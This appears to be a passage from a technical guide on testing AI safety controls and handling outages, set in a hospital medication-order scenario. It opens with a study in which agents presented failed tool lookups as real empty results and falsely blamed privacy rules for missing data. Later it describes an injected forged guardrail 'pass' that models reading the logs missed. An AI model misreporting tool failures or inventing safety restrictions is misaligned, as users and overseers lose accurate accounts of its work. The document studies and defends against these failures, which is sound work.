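In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how agents respond to such failures. The study used 12 imitation business tools, including ones for medical records, contracts and account balances, and 30 routine requests. Every tool call returned the code for success along with an empty list, an empty value, an unknown error code or a record with almost everything missing. Four models each handled every request with every kind of failure, for a total of 480 runs. Another model sorted the agents' answers into three groups.

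| Answer | Neutral instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted a technical failure | 43.2% | Not reported |
| Presented the failure as a real result | 56.6% | Not reported |
| Blamed a privacy or security rule | 0.25% (1 of 396) | 3.95% (15 of 380) |

The second group consists largely of invented "no data" results, such as telling the user that a customer has no transactions when the lookup had failed. The last column shows a repeat of the experiment in which the instructions also told the agents to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information. In 15 of these runs, the agents blamed privacy, security or a similar restriction for the missing data, although no rule in their instructions or the tools' descriptions covered those records. Anyone who read only these answers would have concluded that a safety control had withheld the data, when in fact the tool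 had failed.

The 56.6% figure depends on a fine distinction. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as an invented result, but "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as an honest admission. Many working tools also return an empty list when they find nothing, so an agent that received one had little evidence of a fault. The tools' reply format is partly responsible, because it has no field to show whether the lookup completed.

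The evidence on false safety refusals is weaker. The increase is statistically significant, but it starts from a single case, and nine of the 15 later cases involved the medical-records tool. The study reports no runs in which the tools worked, so some agents might have refused to share a medical record under the stricter instructions even if the tool had returned one.

The study also tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all much older than the best models available when it appeared in July 2026. Each run was a single request with no follow-up. Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs under neutral instructions, mostly because an agent kept retrying until it reached a limit. One person checked the sorting and, in a blind test, agreed with the judging model on 15 of the 16 answers it had labelled as false safety refusals.

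Singh proposes a detector that flags an answer if the tool returned nothing and the answer contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". On the runs with neutral instructions, it raised no false alarms but missed the only false refusal, which used different words. The paper gives no results for the detector on the other 15 false refusals.

It is more reliable to have ordinary code set `completed` and `cause` from the tool's output before any model interprets it. For the groundedness check, the tool should report separately whether the lookup succeeded and which allergies it found. If the lookup failed, the code records a missing verdict, whatever explanation the agent gives.

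## Testing the behaviour and handling an outage

The hospital's declarations state what should happen when a verdict is missing, but nobody has yet shown that the program does it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Engineers therefore cause them on purpose, a practice called fault injection.

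### A test for each kind of missing verdict

For each control, the team tests every kind of missing verdict listed in the control's declaration, on every route where the control runs. It causes the failure, then checks both what the system did and what it recorded. The team needs both checks because the log can show a timeout as a pass, and an order can go out even when the log says it was held.

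Testers should create the fault in the connection between the program and the judge. If they replaced the `order_gate` function with a substitute that returned "timeout", they would skip the error handlers, which are what they most need to test. A small stand-in server can replace the judge and delay its reply, drop the connection or return an invalid response on request. Testers should also check whether the order reached the pharmacy's system, because later code may ignore what the gate returns.

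| Fault | How to cause it | Order gate passes if | Groundedness check passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Use the real judge on one good and one bad item | It submits the good order and withholds the bad one; both records are complete | It sends the good summary and withholds the bad one; both records are complete |
| Absent | Detach the control from the route | No order goes out and the chief pharmacist gets an alert; "absent", "withhold" | Every summary waits and the medical director gets an alert; "absent", "hold" |
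| Timeout | Make the stand-in wait for a minute | Two attempts end within 7 seconds and a pharmacist gets the order; "timeout", "review" | Two attempts end within 20 seconds and the summary joins the queue; "timeout", "hold" |
| Dropped connection | Hang up during the call | One retry, then a pharmacist; "error", "review" | No retry, then the queue; "error", "hold" |
| Expired key | Use a key that no longer works | No retry, then a pharmacist; "error", "review" | No retry, then the queue; "error", "hold" |
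| Nothing usable | Send an empty reply, a refusal, half a JSON object and "unsure", one at a time | One retry, then a pharmacist; "unusable", "review" | The second classifier gets the summary and, if it fails too, a clinician does; "unusable", "review" |
| Partial "allow" | Put the error beyond the last character the judge reads | A pharmacist gets the order; "partial", "review" | A clinician gets the summary; "partial", "review" |
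| Partial "deny" | Use the same text, but have the stand-in deny it | It withholds the order; "partial", "withhold" | A clinician gets the summary; "partial", "review" |

The quoted words are the cause and action the record should contain. In every row except the first, `completed` must also be false, and the caller must see the message specified in the declaration. The table has ten faults if each unusable reply is counted separately, so testing every fault on both routes takes 20 tests per control. The reading-level check needs similar tests, but there a test passes if the summary goes out and the record shows a bypass.

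Except in the "partial" rows, testers should use an order that the healthy gate would allow, because if the program stops a dangerous order during a timeout, a different safeguard may have caught it. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines fault-injection tests of AI agents, makes the related point that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent had different information when it produced that outcome.

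Testers also have to confirm that the fault occurred, because the real judge will still answer if nobody has connected the stand-in server. Marking each test record keeps the tests out of the hospital's coverage figures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that adds such a mark to the affected call's ordinary record.

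To test the "absent" case, testers should try stopping the control's process as well as changing its settings. The robot design *AuthGuard-R* recommends configuring the software so that every command has to pass through the authorisation component. A tester can check this by stopping the component, sending a command and seeing whether the robot moves.

### Evidence from older distributed systems

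The best-known evidence for testing error handlers comes from outside AI. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 randomly selected user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data, most of them across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access or their data.

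In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The mistake was trivial in 35% of the catastrophic failures. For example, the error handler only wrote a line to the log, or contained only a note to finish writing it later. In another 23%, understanding the mistake required knowledge of the system, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed it. Simple tests could therefore have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. The researchers judged that 77% of all 198 failures could be reproduced with a unit test, which exercises a small piece of code on its own.

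One HDFS handler was meant to shut a machine down if its software version was wrong, but it caught every type of error, so a brief glitch in a central server brought down the whole cluster. The hospital's original order gate has a similarly broad handler, `except Exception`, so a programmer's typo would cause the gate to deny every order.

These percentages describe failures, so they don't show how often error handlers work. HBase alone accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases. The sample also includes only problems that users noticed and reported, so it may have missed controls that failed open without anyone noticing. The study is a good reason to run every handler at least once, but it doesn't show how many AI controls have faulty handlers.

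Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. Hadoop's developers already injected errors into their software, and the failures in the sample had probably escaped those tests. The hospital's table follows this advice, since each row comes from a known way the gate can end without a verdict.

### Newer studies of AI applications

Most fault-injection studies of AI applications break the tools an agent uses rather than the controls around it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists tool faults, including connection resets, account suspensions, truncated replies and format changes, and states whether a retry can succeed after each one. A team can compare this list with its own retry rules.

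*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,350 combinations of conditions, using two sizes of one model family and three agent frameworks. Under a harsh set of mostly permanent faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one, but the frameworks differed in how well they handled the faults. Two models from one family are limited evidence, but the result is a reason not to expect a more capable judge to make up for a bad error handler.

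In the closest study to this problem, *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. One type overrode a guardrail, so the log showed "pass" for a request that broke the rules. Five language models then tried to identify the fault from each run's log.

When a tool had returned an error, the models included the right answer in their first three guesses in 23 to 25 of 25 cases. For the forged pass, no model did so in more than one of 25. Three of the models also had a fault-free log of the same request for comparison, but did no better on the forged pass. The models were not the strongest available, and a better one might detect that the request itself broke the rules. But if a forged pass and a real one produce identical log entries, the only way to find the forged one is to judge the content again. A hospital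 that wants to use a model to find bypasses in its logs still needs a record that shows whether the check completed.

### Testing under load

A small test system will expose most faults. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures in their sample needed no more than three machines. The few that need more can be severe. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage of more than four hours on 11 December 2024, which began when the company deployed a new monitoring service. Every machine started running operations "whose cost scaled with the size of the cluster", and together they overwhelmed the servers that manage the clusters (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, 2024). iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — locked out of the control plane*, a training page on the outage, has no practical exercise because the failure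 requires thousands of machines.

The hospital's order gate sends orders to a pharmacist until ten are waiting, so a test with a single order can't show what happens at the limit. Testers should switch the judge off, send orders at the rate of the busiest hour, and check that the program stops adding to the pharmacist's list at ten.

Waiting also uses up capacity. If the hospital produces 100,000 summaries a day, about 1.16 arrive per second. Suppose each occupies one of the program's workers (processes that handle requests) while it is being checked. At two seconds per check, about two workers are busy on average. During an outage, when each summary waits the full 20 seconds, the average rises to about 23. The single-item tests would not reveal that a program with only 20 workers would fall behind, delaying even work that doesn't need the groundedness check.

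### Testing again after upgrades

The hospital should repeat the whole table after any upgrade to the program, the gateway or the judge. AISIX's changes to `fail_open` show that the same configuration can behave differently in a new version. Repeating the table monthly is also sensible, because a provider may change a model without telling its customers.

A control can also keep running after a change but have no effect. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of AI software projects in which evidence, or a control's finding, never reached the decision that depended on it. In one version of NeMo Guardrails, a pattern detector reported a match, but the library released the text because no code connected that result to the decision to block.

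Liao's test places a known marker only in the part of the data that changed, then checks whether the control receives the marker and whether the program acts on it. If a new version of the hospital's software adds attachments to medication orders, the marker should appear only in an attachment. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault. In the NeMo case, a test that checked only whether the detector received the marker would also have passed.

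Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so they don't show how common the problem is. Each case compares a faulty version with its repair, without establishing that an earlier version worked. The study therefore shows that ordinary tests can miss these faults, but not that upgrades usually cause them.

Emergency switches need testing too. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare used a switch made for disabling faulty rules to turn off an internal testing tool. According to Cloudflare (2025), they followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on that type of rule. A bug that had gone unnoticed for years then caused errors for about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. If the hospital has a switch that opens or disables a control, it should first try the switch in a test system, on every control.

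### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" plan

The December outage came less than three weeks after the larger one in November 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan, "Fail Small", to keep one mistake from spreading across the network.

In both outages, a configuration change had reached the whole network within seconds. The company released new software more carefully, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically restored the old version if something went wrong. The plan was to release configuration changes in the same stages. For the hospital, configuration includes the judge's instructions, the deadlines and the failure settings, so a new deadline should reach one ward before the others.

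Cloudflare also began reviewing what each critical service does when another one fails. It said that in the November bot-detection failure, the code that read the faulty file could have used validated defaults. The proxy could also have let traffic through "with a passable classification" when the bot-detection module failed.

The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, which Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. As part of the plan, engineers had automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new task was supposed to request only the address ranges awaiting deletion, but it left a value in the request empty, so the server returned every range and the task began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the incident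 lasted just over six hours. The engineers had tested the steps that a customer would take, but not the task running by itself.

Cloudflare has since reported finishing the plan. A new system releases configuration in stages, monitors the effect and reverses a bad change. If a service can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, the service fails open or closed, as its team has decided for that case. The bot-detection module would fail open. Cloudflare says this work would have avoided both the November and December outages, but this is the company's assessment of its own work.

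### When letting traffic pass is the wrong remedy

Failing open is reasonable for bot detection on most websites, because admitting extra bots for an hour usually does less harm than making the site unreachable. The commentary *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice between failing open and closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. The better choice can differ between customers of the same product, and Cloudflare said after the December outage that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

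For a capability gate, a "passable classification" would be a made-up "allow". The program would submit an order that had never been checked, and the log would show it as approved. Even a quality check that fails open should leave its score empty.

"Fail stale" is more suitable for a gate, as long as only the configuration is old. The judge can still examine today's order using last week's instructions. Reusing last week's verdict on a similar order would be dangerous, because the patient may have developed an allergy since then. Old instructions can be dangerous too, for example if the pharmacists banned a combination of drugs yesterday. The hospital could have the gate use instructions up to a day old and block orders if the instructions are older.

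### The outage procedure

Suppose the order gate's coverage falls sharply at ten in the morning. Staff should work through these steps in order:

1. *Confirm that verdicts are missing.* Staff look at coverage and causes for each route, and send the gate one harmless order and one dangerous order. If it denies both and marks the records complete, the judge is running but giving wrong verdicts. That calls for a return to its earlier instructions, and the failure declaration doesn't apply. If verdicts are missing, staff note when the first one failed to arrive, which may be well before the alert.
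2. *Apply the declaration.* The program should have done this already, so staff check the pharmacy's system for unchecked orders. They also stop unrelated changes, as Cloudflare did after its December outage, because a second change would make the cause harder to find.
3. *Decide on any override.* The owner named in the declaration makes this decision. The engineer on call can operate the switch but shouldn't decide alone, since engineers are under pressure to end the outage and may not know the medical risk.
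4. *Tell users what was not checked.* The message should name the control, the period and what readers should do. For a failure of the reading-level check, it might be "We did not check the readability of summaries sent between 10:00 and 10:40. Please ring the ward if anything is unclear." Cloudflare now gives customers updates at fixed intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even if it has nothing new to report.
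5. *Restore the control in stages.* Staff send the two test orders again, then a tenth of the traffic, and watch both coverage and the share of denials before they send the rest. The held work may need several kinds of repair. After the February outage, many Cloudflare customers could restore their own service, but others had lost settings that engineers had to put back on every machine.
6. *Re-check what was released.* The team searches the records for work that went out without a complete check, including work released before the alert.

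### Overrides and re-checking

The order gate's declaration allows overrides only for single orders. In a long outage, people will also ask to open the gate to every order. At about 417 orders an hour, with 0.2% of them bad, an open gate would release about one bad order every 72 minutes.

If the hospital wants to allow this in a disaster, it should change the declaration before one happens. It could require the chief pharmacist and the medical director to agree in writing, limit the opening to certain wards and drugs, and have the gate close automatically after 30 minutes. An extension would need a new decision.

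Opening the gate to everything for 30 minutes would release about 208 unchecked orders. A pharmacist spending three minutes on each would need more than ten hours to read them, so it makes sense to put them through the restored gate first and have pharmacists read those it denies. Orders that nurses haven't yet carried out take priority because the hospital can still cancel them. If a patient has already received the drug, ward staff need to know at once so that they can treat or monitor the patient.

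The restored gate should also check orders that doctors submitted themselves during the outage. Doctors working in a hurry with an unfamiliar procedure may well have made more mistakes than usual. These orders never passed through the assistant, so they don't appear in its list of bypasses.

### When staff need the failed control to log in

Repairs can depend on the control that has failed. During Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots, stopped working. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in and had no API access token couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare's security systems also kept its own staff from the tools they needed. In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, the overloaded management servers prevented engineers from applying the fix, according to iximiuz Labs.

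A hospital could have the same problem with an AI agent that maintains its servers. Suppose the agent's commands pass through a gate that uses the same judge as the order gate. If the judge goes down and an engineer asks the agent to restart it, the gate will block the command.

The remedy is "break-glass" access, a second way in that doesn't use the judge, its provider or the ordinary login page. Cloudflare built such routes for 18 key services after finding that its earlier ones were open to only a handful of people and gave them few tools. More than 200 team members practised in a drill on 7 April 2026. DZone, a site for software developers, lists emergency access and fault-injection tests among OpenAI's responses to its own outage.

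This access bypasses a control by design, so an attacker would want it too. The hospital should give it to named people, raise an alert whenever someone uses it, and remove it when the repair is over. A drill should start with everyone logged out, since an engineer whose session is still active won't notice that the login page has failed.

### A checklist for judging another team's system

A reviewer should ask for evidence that the team could produce only if it had done the work. The most informative evidence is a live demonstration in which the team disconnects the judge in a test system and the reviewer watches what happens to the next piece of work and reads its record.

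| Question | Evidence to ask for | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team know where its controls run? | The grid of routes and controls, with the date of the last comparison with the code | It covers only the chat window |
| Has someone chosen the failure behaviour? | The declaration, its history of changes and the names of the owners | The answer is "We use the default" |
| Are the gates really gates? | For each control, what an "allow" permits and who reads the work afterwards | A control against serious harm counts as a quality check because it is about accuracy |
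| Does the program follow the declaration? | Results for every row of the test table, on every route | The tests cover only timeouts, or the judge always answers |
| Does it still do so under load? | A test at peak traffic with the judge off, including the fallbacks | Nobody has used the second classifier since installing it |
| Do the tests continue? | Results from before and after the latest upgrade | The latest results are older than the current version |
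| Do the records distinguish the cases? | One real record each of a pass, a violation, a bypass and a fail-closed refusal | Two of them look the same |
| Is the coverage figure sound? | The calculation for each route, and the source of the count of work due | The count comes from the control's own log |
| Will another layer catch bad work? | What that layer caught with the first control switched off | Both layers use the same model or endpoint |
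| Who can open a control? | The log of overrides, with reasons, start times and end times | An override has no end time |
| What happened in the last outage? | The timeline, the message to users and the list of released work with its later verdicts | The team restored the service and re-checked nothing |
| Can staff repair the control while it is down? | The report of a drill that began with everyone logged out | The emergency login uses the same control |
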